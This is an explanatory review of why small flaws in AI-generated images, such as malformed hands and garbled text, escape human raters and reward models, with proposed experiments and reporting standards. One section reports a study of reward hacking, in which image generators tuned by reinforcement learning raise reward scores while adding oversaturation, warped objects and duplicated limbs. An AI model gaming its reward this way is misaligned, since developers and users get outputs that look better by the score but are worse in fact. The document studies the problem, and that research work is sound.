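The low agreement on overall scores is informative because the annotators were trained and saw the same images in both tasks. Eldesokey and colleagues point out that combining local flaws into one number can penalise minor defects too heavily. One annotator may take off three points for a bad hand, while another takes off one because the rest of the picture is good. A preference vote also requires raters to weigh flaws against the rest of the image, so they can disagree about how much a flaw matters even when they all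 see it.

The high agreement on painted areas is less impressive than it looks, because alpha for numerical scores usually squares the difference between two values, so a few images with large flaws can dominate the result. In an invented example, two annotators mark flaws in ten images. On nine images, one annotator paints nothing and the other paints 0.2% of the picture. On the tenth, they paint 5.0% and 5.2%. Alpha is about 0.99, even though they disagree on whether nine of the images have any flaw. The wide margin of error around 0.82, from 0.56 to 0.89, would fit a result that depends on a few images.

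Eldesokey and colleagues also report that extreme disagreement fell to zero when annotators painted the flaws. They call a disagreement extreme when two scores differ by at least 40% of the scale. For painted areas, this appears to mean that the amounts two annotators marked would have to differ by at least 40% of the picture, which would hardly ever happen with ordinary flaws.

Annotators looking at small copies could all miss the same flaw, so agreement does not establish accuracy. Eldesokey and colleagues do not report how large the images appeared or whether annotators could zoom in, so readers can't tell from alpha how many flaws went unseen.

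A score based on area also gives small flaws very little weight. In a later evaluation of four generators, the average painted area was between 0.2% and 0.5% of the image. Eldesokey and colleagues take the nearly perfect scores as a sign that recent generators have largely overcome such flaws. But in a 1024-by-1024-pixel image, a hand measuring 100 by 100 pixels covers only about 1% of the picture, so an image with an obviously malformed hand can still score 99%. A false join between two fingers that measures 10 by 40 pixels covers just 0.04%. The painted regions are more useful than the score because they show where the flaw is.

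For text, the researchers found a measure that does not depend on size. They compared a yes-or-no question about whether the text was right, a graded score, and a method in which annotators judged each requested word separately. Annotators also marked gaps between words where the generator had added extra text. The score for an image was:

word accuracy = (correct words − gaps with extra text) ÷ words requested, with a minimum of 0

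If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" but the last word is garbled and a stray word follows it, the accuracy is (2 correct words − 1 stray word) ÷ 3 intended words, or 33%. Every word counts equally, regardless of its size.

Alpha was 0.63 for the yes-or-no question, 0.81 for the graded score and 0.89 for the word-by-word method. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so checking each word may not be better than giving a graded score. When the researchers compared the individual judgements on words and gaps, alpha reached 0.96. Annotators probably could not have agreed so closely about individual words unless they could read most of them. Apparently their screens were good enough for this text, and the weaker agreement on the yes-or-no question came largely from the question itself, because an annotator who sees one bent letter in a long sentence has to decide whether the text as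 a whole is right.

### A quick look and a long one

Raters can also miss a flaw because they don't look at it for long enough. In the viewing-time experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy in recognising generated images rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. For real photographs, accuracy also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds but then levelled off.

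Because the viewing times were random, differences between people or their screens are unlikely to explain why accuracy improved with longer viewing. The screens must have shown useful evidence that people missed at a glance. Accuracy rose sharply for some images, in one case from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty.

Kamali and colleagues labelled the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of answers had identified correctly by type of flaw, to find out which flaws take longest to notice. The types included stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin and a cinematic look; anatomical flaws, such as bad hands; and functional flaws, such as garbled text, slack guitar strings and clothing with impossible buttons or straps. An image could have several types.

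| Flaws in the image | Accuracy after 1 second | Accuracy after 5 seconds | Reported improvement from 1 second to unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 11% |
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 18% |

Functional flaws were the hardest to spot at a glance, and extra viewing time helped people spot them more than it did for other flaws. Kamali and colleagues explain that these flaws often appear away from the main subject and that people need to know what the object should look like. Many are also small, so a small display often obscures the same details that people miss in a quick look. People looking through small images in an app in a hurry can miss a garbled label for both reasons.

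Extra viewing time improved detection of anatomical flaws no more than detection of stylistic ones. This is some evidence against the idea that hurried raters see only the overall look of a picture and miss hands in particular. The participants' comments also count against it. An AI model sorted the explanations people gave for calling an image generated, and 61% mentioned anatomy, compared with 30% for style and 21% for functional flaws. Yet the researchers found functional flaws in 59% of the images they labelled and anatomical ones in 51%. The comparison is loose because people also commented on images outside the labelled set, but it suggests that participants check bodies more readily than buttons or lettering.

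Cutting the viewing time from twenty seconds to one lowered the recognition of generated images by 10 points. In the experiment by Hulzebosch and colleagues, reducing the width of generated faces from 1024 to 512 pixels lowered recognition by 11 points, and reducing it to 256 pixels lowered recognition by 22.5. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different generators and participants, and the size experiment showed only faces. Still, the results give no reason to treat display size as trivial compared with attention, at least when images are shown at a quarter of their original width.

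A quick look could impair preference votes more than Kamali and colleagues' figures imply. Their participants knew that some images were fake and were trying to spot them. The site also gave the right answer after every image, so they could learn what to look for. Rapidata's volunteers had about two seconds per image and, on the preference question, no reason to search for mistakes. However, people who fail to notice that an image is generated may still sense that a hand looks wrong and choose the other picture.

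### A taste for the overall look

Some preferences for colour and contrast probably reflect what people like, and would remain on a large screen with unlimited time. Kirstain and colleagues found a likely example in the Pick-a-Pic votes when they compared images that one generator had made at different guidance scales. At each step of producing an image, such a generator makes one prediction that uses the prompt and another that ignores it. It then exaggerates the difference:

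prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A higher guidance scale, w, makes the image follow the prompt more closely and tends to increase its contrast and colour saturation. Users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3.

They did so even though high guidance worsens the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of photographs. In a separate test of nine models on 100 captions, the ranking by FID had a correlation of −0.90 with people's judgements, so the models with the best FID scores tended to be the ones people liked least.

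This shows that people often prefer a look that is less like a photograph, but not that they accept worse hands to get it. FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't directly measure whether hands are correct, and it also gets worse when a generator's images are too alike. High guidance may even improve some details by making objects clearer. Users wrote the prompts themselves, so they may have chosen the images at scale 9 for matching the prompt better, regardless of colour.

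Small displays could strengthen such a preference even if they do not cause it. If high guidance produced more fine artefacts, users with small displays would favour it more than users with large ones, because small copies hide those artefacts. Kirstain and colleagues did not compare votes by display size, so this remains a prediction.

Style may also explain another result in the same data. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1, although Dreamlike is the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training. They may have liked the look of its images, but the extra training could also have improved its faces and hands. Kirstain and colleagues did not count flaws in either generator's images.

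A direct test of voters' priorities would need pairs in which one image has better colour and composition but less correct detail, such as badly drawn hands. None of these studies selected such pairs, but existing data might contain some. The RichHF-18K annotators marked flaws in images from Pick-a-Pic. For pairs in which the annotators examined both images, researchers could check how often the voter chose the one with more marked flaws, and whether that happened more often when the flaws were small. The result would not distinguish the effect of a small screen from that of hurried voting, but it would show how strongly small flaws influenced the votes that developers use for training.

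## Whether reward models inherit the neglect of small flaws

A generator learns from the votes only through a reward model, and a small flaw can get lost at three points. The votes may not reflect it, because raters missed it or didn't mind it. The copy of the image given to the reward model may be too small to show it. Learning to detect the flaw may also hardly change the objective that the reward model is trained to improve. A small display affects only the votes, so showing raters larger images would not fix the other two problems.

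### A second reduction before scoring

As *JoLT* reported, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPS v2) score only a 224-pixel copy of the image. PickScore and HPS v2 have the same starting point. Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both took CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists, and trained it further on their votes. The version they used, ViT-H/14, normally takes images of 224 pixels. The score is:

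score = T × (numbers for the prompt · numbers for the image)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and T is a constant learned in training. The score can therefore reflect a detail of a hand only if that detail is preserved first in the 224-pixel copy and then in the single list of numbers for the whole picture.

The table compares this copy, reduced by a factor of 4.6, with the earlier example of two images side by side on a phone.

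| Detail in a 1024-pixel image | Size on the phone (device pixels) | Size in the reward model's copy (pixels) | Minimum needed (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 20 pixels high | 10 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Finger spacing, person 1024 pixels tall | 6.4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Finger spacing, person 512 pixels tall | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

The reward model's copy of the image contains less detail than the phone screen does. Small visual angles don't limit the model, so it can in principle use every pixel it gets, but the person's fingers stay separate in its copy only if the person takes up at least about 70% of the image's height. As on the phone, a larger file doesn't help.

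Shrinking images before the reward model receives them can waste careful labels. Suppose raters compare two images at full size and reject the one that shows a hand with six fingers. In the model's smaller copies, the hands look equally good, so training can only attribute the raters' choice to some other difference between the images or treat it as noise. If small figures tend to have bad hands, the model might learn to mark down all images with small figures, including the well-drawn ones.

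### Scores for clean and flawed images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether scoring models penalise generation flaws. They collected 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt. People had judged one image in each pair to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them. The table shows how often each model scored the clean image higher. The last column counts a tie as half.

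| Scoring model | What it is meant to score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Aesthetic Score | Attractiveness | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of the requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
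| ORM | Match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | Freedom from artefacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. HPS v2 and DeQA fall within that range. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than guessing, which suggests that the flawed images were better in some other way. The two images in a pair share a prompt but may differ in colours and composition, so the flawed one may have had stronger colours.

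HPS v2 can fail this test and still predict votes well, if flaws like these decide few votes. It agreed with 83.3% of the annotators' choices on the test set that Wu and colleagues built. Suppose, hypothetically, that small flaws decide 5% of votes. A model that guesses on those and gets every other vote right is still 97.5% accurate. Training minimises the error over all pairs, and learning about small flaws would reduce that error only slightly. A developer who compares models by accuracy will hardly notice the gap. The labels in Hong and colleagues' test also record which image has artefacts, not which one people prefer, so a preference model that scores a flawed image higher is working as intended if most people prefer that image.

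The 14-point gap between ImageReward and HPS v2 is harder to explain by input size, because both apparently receive 224-pixel images. The labels are a more likely reason, since Xu and colleagues had annotators rate fidelity and mark misshapen bodies before ranking the images. ImageReward also builds on BLIP, which combines text and image features before scoring, while HPS v2 builds on CLIP. But when Xu and colleagues trained BLIP and CLIP on the same labels, BLIP predicted preferences only about 2 points better (65.1% against 63.0%). The base model may matter more for flaws than for preferences in general, but I would still bet on the labels.

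Grounding DINO and ORM mostly failed by giving both images the same score, which happened in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three-quarters of the time.

ArtifactReward, the detector that Hong and colleagues built themselves, uses no preference votes. It puts a yes-or-no question about unrealistic artefacts to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that takes images and text, and converts the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

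score = p(no) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question without changing the model. Their procedure collects images that the model misclassifies with the current wording, generates revised wordings from those errors, and keeps the ones that best separate clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes intentional surrealism. The procedure needed about 200 labelled images. The 80% result may be too favourable, since the researchers describe no separate set of test images. Qwen2.5-VL can also take images larger than 224 pixels, so some of its lead over HPS v2 may come from input that shows the flaws in more detail.

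### What a generator learns from these scores

Hong and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to tune two versions of the image generator Janus-Pro, with one billion and seven billion parameters, to score higher on some of these reward models. Such tuning risks reward hacking, in which the scores rise but the images don't improve by the standard the scores were supposed to measure.

Training on HPS v2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM led to plainer scenes with the requested objects in the middle. The researchers found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged figures, such as a human body with a bear's head, with every reward, including HPS v2 and Grounding DINO combined. They identified these flaws by looking at the images and did not count them.

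They also had an AI model, GPT-4o, score the images on a set of test prompts. Higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Realism, smaller version | Attractiveness, smaller version | Realism, larger version | Attractiveness, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS v2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

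In the larger version, training on HPS v2 made the images more attractive and less realistic, as one would expect from a reward that favours colour over correct detail. In the smaller version it improved both, perhaps because that generator started out so weak. The evidence that HPS v2 adds flaws is therefore mixed. None of the existing rewards raised the ArtifactReward score meaningfully during training, so it is safer to conclude that they changed the style and left the flaws in place. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS v2 made the images more realistic but somewhat less attractive in both versions. No human raters confirmed these scores, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same flaws that Qwen2.5-VL misses.

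### How much small displays can explain

Small displays can't be the whole cause of these failures. Grounding DINO is an object detector and ORM checks images against prompts. Neither is a model of human preference, yet generators trained on them also drew distorted and duplicated objects. The training objective is enough to explain this, because a detector can reward a warped racket as long as it still recognises it as a racket.

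Heavy downsampling can't be the whole cause either. Janus-Pro makes small images, probably 384 pixels wide, and a model with a 224-pixel input would shrink them by a factor of only 1.7. A human body with a bear's head is easy to recognise at that size and on a phone.

However, showing that one cause is sufficient does not rule out the others. HPS v2 was trained on votes from annotators who may have missed small flaws. Hong and colleagues also describe mostly large flaws, whereas display size and input size should matter most for small ones. A test with fused fingers or garbled lettering in 1024-pixel images might point to a different main cause.

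### Training with smaller and larger images

Reward models can tolerate some loss of detail. In *PaCo-RL*, Ping, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to draw sets of four matching pictures, such as the same dentist in different scenes, arranged in a two-by-two grid. One reward model scored how consistent the pictures were with each other, and CLIP scored how well they fitted the prompt. Training with grids 512 pixels wide began with lower scores than training with 1024-pixel grids but caught up after about 50 epochs. Training with 256-pixel grids failed, which Ping and colleagues attribute to a lack of visual detail for the reward models to score.

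Ping and colleagues also generated sets at all three sizes and compared the scores. Depending on the measure, the correlation between half-size and full-size scores was between 0.725 and 0.848. At a quarter of the size, the correlations were much weaker, especially for aesthetics and consistency. They call the half-size correlations strong, and these were evidently strong enough for training. But if the scores follow bell curves, between 18% and 24% of randomly chosen pairs of sets would change order between full and half size.

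Ping and colleagues cut each grid into its four pictures before scoring, so the pictures in their successful half-size training were only 256 pixels wide. At that width, the fingers of a person half as tall as the frame are about 1.6 pixels apart, too close to count. The training presumably worked because faces, styles and layouts remain recognisable at that size, so its success doesn't show that a reward model can judge hands as well after an image is halved. The generator also drew new images at each size instead of shrinking finished ones, so poor drawing at the smallest size may have contributed to the training's failure there.

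Pinterest instead enlarged its reward model's input. *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives product photographs new backgrounds and extends photographs at the top and bottom. Trained reviewers check the results for defects. To save reviewing time, a reward model trained on past reviews first picks the most promising of several candidates. The model used to receive each tall image padded to a 224-pixel square. Wang and colleagues changed the input to 416 by 608 pixels, to match the generator's output and capture fine detail. If the padding preserved the image's proportions, the image filled only about 153 by 224 pixels of the old input, so the new input represents it with roughly seven times as many pixels.

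Pinterest gives no separate figure for the effect of this change. Choosing the better of two candidates raised the share of usable images by a relative 7%, and choosing the best of eight raised it by 10%, but those gains reflect the whole reward model. The change is still some evidence, because Pinterest pays for every review and had a practical reason to find out what its model was missing.

The labels at Pinterest also differ from preference votes. Reviewers look at the original and the generated image for around five seconds each, then say whether there is a defect. The model learns the probability that a reviewer will flag one, so an attractive background can't make up for a damaged product the way good light can make up for a bad hand in a preference vote. Reviewers may still miss some defects in such a short look.

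### The same failure in image enlargement

The same problem occurs in programs that enlarge photographs. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three of these programs to score higher on CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality. The CLIP-IQA score rose on every set of test photographs, while every other measure they reported got worse. On one set, the program DiT4SR's CLIP-IQA score rose from 0.578 to 0.583, but its score on MUSIQ, another automatic quality measure, fell from 71.8 to 70.5. The enlarged photographs had visible local artefacts and an unrealistic, painterly look.

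Liu and colleagues blame the single overall score, which barely reacts to a small distorted patch. Their replacement keeps the part of CLIP-IQA that analyses the image, but adds a second part that maps where the image is damaged. The overall score then depends on the map:

overall score = g(image features × damage map)

Here g is a small network that turns the result into one number. To train the map, the researchers made 30,000 images with damage in known places by pasting regions of badly enlarged photographs into the intact originals and calculating the difference. Training also pushes the model to score the intact photograph above the patched one, and the patched one above the fully enlarged one.

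With this reward, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score rose to 73.5. When Liu and colleagues calculated the overall score and the map separately and then combined the results, the MUSIQ score reached only 72.3, so making the overall score depend on the map accounts for part of the improvement. In a user study, people found the retrained program's images more realistic than the original's 78.9% of the time. The study did not compare them with images from the version trained on CLIP-IQA.

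No rater had to spot the damage on a screen to create these labels, so display size could not limit them. The improvement suggests that better labels and a better objective can make a model more sensitive to local flaws even without a larger input, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss their input size. The pasted damage consists of enlargement errors, and it's unclear how well the method would work for an extra finger, which has no intact original to compare with.

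### Separating labels, input size and objective

The comparisons above rarely change one thing at a time, which makes it hard to say how much each cause contributes.

| Comparison | Labels | Input size | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 and ImageReward, tested by Hong and colleagues | Different | Apparently the same | Similar | 53% and 68% on clean and flawed pairs |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward, tested by Hong and colleagues | Different | Possibly larger | Different | 53% and 80% on the same pairs |
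| Full-size and quarter-size training by Ping and colleagues | Same | Smaller images | Same | Quarter-size training failed |
| Old and new input used by Wang and colleagues | Defect reviews | Larger | Not compared | No separate result |
| CLIP-IQA and the replacement by Liu and colleagues | Different | Not discussed | Different | Other quality measures improved instead of falling |

An experiment could separate the causes by varying the raters' display and the model's input independently. Researchers would show the same pairs of 1024-pixel images to two randomly assigned groups of raters, at 256 device pixels for one group and 1024 for the other, much as Wiedemann and colleagues did with photographs. They would then train the same reward model twice on each group's votes, once with a 224-pixel input and once with a larger one. They would test all four models on pairs that differ only in a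 small flaw, such as an image with a malformed hand and a copy in which an artist has repaired it. If the two images differed in other ways, a model might score the flawed one higher because it had better colours.

If small displays make the votes less reliable, the models trained on large-display votes should score the repaired image higher more often, though perhaps only with the larger input. If neither set of votes helps at 224 pixels but the large-display votes help with the larger input, then removing only the small display or only the small input is not enough. All four models may also stay close to 50% even though raters with the large display clearly preferred the repaired images. The training objective would then be the most likely cause, and the next step would be to train on marked flaws instead of votes. If those raters showed no preference for the repaired images, they either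 overlooked the flaws or did not mind them, and a larger display alone would change little.

The test would need more than 202 pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 53% to 60%, researchers would need about 800 pairs for each model, or fewer if the models mostly agree on the same pairs.

Researchers could run a simpler test without collecting new votes. They would crop the malformed hand and the repaired one, enlarge both crops to 224 pixels, and score them with an existing reward model. If the repaired hand scores higher in the crops but not in the full images, the model can penalise the flaw, but its input size obscures it in the full image. Equal scores in the crops would suggest that the votes or the objective cause the neglect, but this evidence would be weaker because most of the images these models trained on are unlike a close-up of a hand.

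## How to display images so that small flaws can be rated

To keep small flaws visible, a rating page can show one image pixel per screen pixel and let people pan across large images, as Wiedemann and colleagues did. This makes the detail large enough to see on an ordinary monitor. But on a laptop with 220 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 cm, an image pixel spans 0.66 arcminutes, barely above the average limit of human vision, 0.64 arcminutes.

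A safer rule for generated images is to give each image pixel at least one CSS pixel. On that laptop, which has a device pixel ratio of 2, an image pixel then spans 1.3 arcminutes, and the screen still shows every pixel in the file.

The main drawback of showing images at full size is the space they need. Two 1024-pixel images side by side take up 2,048 pixels, more than the width of a 1920-pixel monitor, so raters have to pan and may never bring a hand near the edge into view. Wiedemann and colleagues therefore logged which area of the image was in view and when. Such a log can show which votes were cast without the hand ever appearing on the screen, but not whether the rater looked at the hand when it did appear. A page with its own zoom control can also log zooming.

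### Requirements for the screen

Wiedemann and colleagues required a screen larger than 14 inches with at least 1920 by 1080 pixels. They checked most device details automatically, asked participants for the rest, and made them keep the browser window maximised. *CSFlow* (2026), a paper on an image-generation method, describes a simpler approach. The researchers told volunteers to use a laptop or larger display, showed every image at its original 512 by 512 pixels, and did not otherwise control viewing conditions.

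Excluding phones can remove most of the available raters. In Kim and Kim's experiment, four in five participants used a phone. The remaining raters may also have different tastes, which matters if the ratings are meant to represent the public.

A laboratory gives the most control over viewing conditions. For *Foveated Diffusion* (2026), a paper on generating images with full detail only where the viewer looks, participants used a headrest 63.5 cm from a 40-inch monitor. Each of the monitor's 1920 by 1080 pixels spanned 2.5 arcminutes, almost four times the smallest detail the average eye can resolve, so an ordinary large screen is enough to make small flaws visible. But a full-screen image spanned about 45 degrees, so a rater would have to look around it to find the flaws. Participants also have to come to the laboratory.

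### Bringing raters closer to the detail

A rating page can also require raters to zoom in before they vote. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2024), raters comparing two compressed versions of a photograph similarly had to switch to the original at least once before answering. Compulsory zooming is stricter than the instruction to zoom that Koltsov and colleagues gave their text raters, but people can still zoom in and out without inspecting anything. Zooming also takes time. If it adds five seconds to a four-second vote, raters can cast fewer than half as many votes in the same period.

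Enlarged crops save raters from having to zoom. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) describes a study that asked participants not to zoom and showed them crops of half the original width and height, enlarged twofold, so everyone saw the same detail. According to the paper, larger enlargements cause visible pixelation, and a crop can leave out areas with worse damage.

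Showing the crop beside the whole image reduces the risk of missing damage elsewhere. It also lets raters inspect details closely on a phone, since a crop a quarter as wide as the image, displayed at the image's full width, makes a hand four times as wide. But the page then needs room for four pictures per pair. Software could choose the crops by finding hands, faces and text. It would have to crop them in every image, including the correct ones, because otherwise raters could infer from a crop that something was wrong. Even then, enlarging hands draws attention to them, and may make raters penalise bad hands more than they otherwise would.

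### Separate questions for appeal and correctness

If raters give only one overall vote, researchers cannot tell whether the raters missed a flaw or forgave it. *Alchemist* (2025), a paper on selecting training data for image generators, used trained assessors to compare pairs of images on four criteria, including aesthetic quality and the presence and severity of defects. Three assessors judged each pair, and the researchers tested each criterion separately. This lets assessors prefer an image for its aesthetic quality and still rate it worse on defects, if the display makes the defects visible.

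The *CSFlow* study also separated the two judgements. Volunteers first marked single images as correct or failed, and only pairs of correct images went on to the preference vote. This gives a cleaner comparison of taste, but the votes alone would be unsuitable for training a reward model to notice flaws, because no image in them lost due to a visible failure. A developer would also have to train on the correct-or-failed labels.

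The wording of the questions also affects the ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared general questions about quality with more specific ones, such as whether an image looked AI-generated or real. For realism ratings of 200 images, the specific version raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.18 to 0.39.

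The choice of raters also made a large difference. Otani and colleagues repeated the task with differently screened groups from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

| Screening, besides an age requirement | Median time per task (seconds) | Realism of generated images (out of 5) | Realism of photographs (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience and location | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
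| Experience, location and a short test | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| The platform's "Masters" qualification | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The gap between photographs and generated images was about twice as large for the Masters as for the group screened only for experience. This supports the view that display size is a minor factor, since nobody had changed the display. However, Otani and colleagues found that stricter screening shrank the pool of raters and made the work take longer, particularly when they added the test.

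### Does close inspection exaggerate flaws?

People who think images should be rated as they appear in normal use can object that these remedies make raters lower their scores for flaws they would otherwise never notice. The objection is sound if developers treat the close-up rating as the only correct one. Developers can avoid this by collecting and reporting ratings at both the normal and close-up sizes.

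Image compression researchers already do something similar. Testolina and colleagues collected "boosted" comparisons, in which they enlarged the images twofold, doubled each compressed image's difference from the original, and alternated the compressed image with the original ten times a second. They also collected plain comparisons without these changes. According to *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), the standard ISO/IEC 29170-3 now specifies both methods. Of the three boosting techniques, only enlargement can be applied directly to generated images, because the other two require an original.

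Boosting roughly doubled the measured damage, so inspection aids can overstate the damage people see in plain viewing. Testolina and colleagues corrected for this by fitting curves that convert boosted scores into scores for plain viewing. The relation depended on both the photograph and the type of damage, so they used a separate curve for each of the 25 combinations of photograph and compression method.

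Such curves are unlikely to work for generated images, because they apply the same correction to any two images with the same score, even if the small display hides worse flaws in one of them. Publishing both results is safer. In the earlier example, a developer making thumbnails could use image A's 57% of the votes, and one making posters could use its 40%.

A team could rate images at both sizes without doubling the work by collecting most votes at full size and repeating a random sample at the smaller size. Testolina and colleagues used a similarly uneven split, with 3,600 boosted questions and 1,050 plain ones. Different people should judge the two sizes, since anyone who has seen a bad hand at full size will look for it in the thumbnail.

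### An experiment to settle the main dispute

The experiment would test how much a flaw lowers an image's chance of winning, and whether that cost depends on display size. Researchers would start with pairs of images, A and B, made from the same prompt. They would prepare two versions of A that differ only in one flaw of known size, and show each version against the same B:

cost of the flaw = A's win rate with the flaw repaired − A's win rate with the flaw

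Showing the two versions of A side by side would be simpler, but raters would see two nearly identical pictures and look for the difference. They would then find flaws they would miss in an ordinary pair.

*SalArt VQA* produced suitable images by adding flaws to clean areas instead of repairing bad ones. Software outlined a hand, foot or face in a generated image, and an image generator redrew that area up to five times, without any instruction to make a mistake. Annotators kept a result only if it had one clear flaw and the rest of the picture looked unchanged. This produced 119 matched pairs, but their flaws are obvious, so the experiment would also need subtler ones.

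The researchers would show 1024-pixel images at 1024 and 256 device pixels on ordinary monitors wide enough for two full-size images. They would test each size with two viewing times (four seconds and unlimited) and two questions. One question would ask which image people prefer, and the other which has fewer mistakes. That makes eight conditions, each with two versions of A. The researchers would need to assign conditions at random, as Kamali and colleagues did in their viewing-time experiment.

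The flaws should come in at least two sizes. In a person half as tall as the frame, the fingers are about 6.4 pixels apart at full size but only 1.6 in the thumbnail, too close for the screen to show them separately. In a close-up where the hand is 512 pixels wide at full size, the fingers are still 32 pixels apart in the thumbnail. If the thumbnail reduces the rating penalty for the small flaw but not for the large one, it is probably hiding the small one. If it reduces both penalties equally, people may be judging small pictures less strictly.

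### How many votes the experiment needs

Suppose that A wins 50% of votes with the flaw and 55% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs n independent votes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 1,560 votes for each version in each condition.

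This is enough to show that a flaw lowers the win rate at one display size. Showing that the drop differs between sizes takes more votes, because it means comparing four win rates, each with its own random error. Detecting a five-point difference between the drops takes about 3,100 votes per version at each size, or roughly 12,500 in total. Covering all combinations of viewing time and question raises the total to about 50,000, and testing two flaw sizes doubles it to about 100,000. That is feasible, since Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected over two million votes.

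A larger effect would be much easier to detect. In the invented example, A loses about 22 points because of the malformed hand when 90% of raters notice it, and 5 when only 20% do. About 260 votes per version at each size would be enough to detect that difference.

These figures assume independent votes, but votes on the same images or from the same person tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the number of votes by:

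1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes per pair and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. With 20 votes per pair and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises the 1,560 votes to about 4,500. Collecting more and more votes on the same images helps very little, because at that ρ any number of votes on 119 pairs is equivalent to at most 1,190 independent ones.

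Using the same pairs in every condition would cancel some of this similarity, since an attractive B is equally attractive each time. Adding pairs would still be better than adding votes per pair. A limit on votes per person would also help, and Otani and colleagues set theirs at 250 tasks in their main study.

### Which result would support which view

The distortion and ordinary-use views predict similar votes but differ on what those votes are worth. To test the ordinary-use view, the researchers would need to let people vote on thumbnails, then show some of them the same pair at full size and the others the thumbnails again. Both groups could then change their answers. The group that sees the thumbnails twice would show how many people change their answers merely because they are asked again.

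| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| The small flaw costs much more at full size, even with unlimited viewing time, while the large flaw costs about the same at both sizes | Distortion |
| The small flaw's cost hardly changes with size but changes a lot with viewing time or question | Minor-factor |
| Raters spot the small flaw at full size when asked about mistakes, but it costs almost nothing in preference votes | Minor-factor |
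| The thumbnail hides the small flaw, and seeing the full-size pair changes few votes | Ordinary-use |

To support the view that display size is a minor factor, a test would need a margin of error small enough to rule out any difference between sizes that is large enough to matter. Failing to find a difference would not be enough. With 3,100 independent votes per version at each size, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way.

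### What a dataset should report

Otani and colleagues made an early attempt to standardise the reporting of such studies. They surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, 20 of which included human evaluation. Only four of those 20 gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well raters agreed. Some studies showed every image at 256 by 256 pixels, while others showed different generators' images at different resolutions, which could favour one generator for reasons unrelated to the quality of its pictures.

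Their reporting template covers the number of prompts and raters, the rating scale, pay, qualifications, instructions and agreement. It also has an entry for the interface, which their example fills with a screenshot, but none for display size.

Later standards don't appear to have filled this gap for generated images. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) offers a framework for assessing how researchers report human evaluations of generated text. It also warns that existing reproducibility frameworks have not fully solved the underlying problems, even where researchers adopted them. ISO/IEC 29170-3 is for compressed images that can be compared with an original.

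A dataset of preferences between generated images should add the following to Otani and colleagues' template:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Native size, and the size of the file the page sent | A reduced file limits detail on every screen |
| CSS width and device pixel ratio for each vote | Together with the file size, they give the reduction factor |
| Screen size and viewing distance, measured or estimated | They determine how large a flaw looks |
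| Number and arrangement of images, including crops | They affect both the space for each image and the rater's attention |
| Whether raters could zoom, had to zoom and did zoom | The initial display size may not be the largest they saw |
| Area in view and time before the vote | They identify votes cast without seeing part of an image |
| Individual votes with anonymous rater numbers | They allow others to correct for votes that share a rater or pair |

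Researchers who compare ratings with measured image properties also need to know the displayed size. According to *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024), several of these properties depend on image size, though average colour is less affected.

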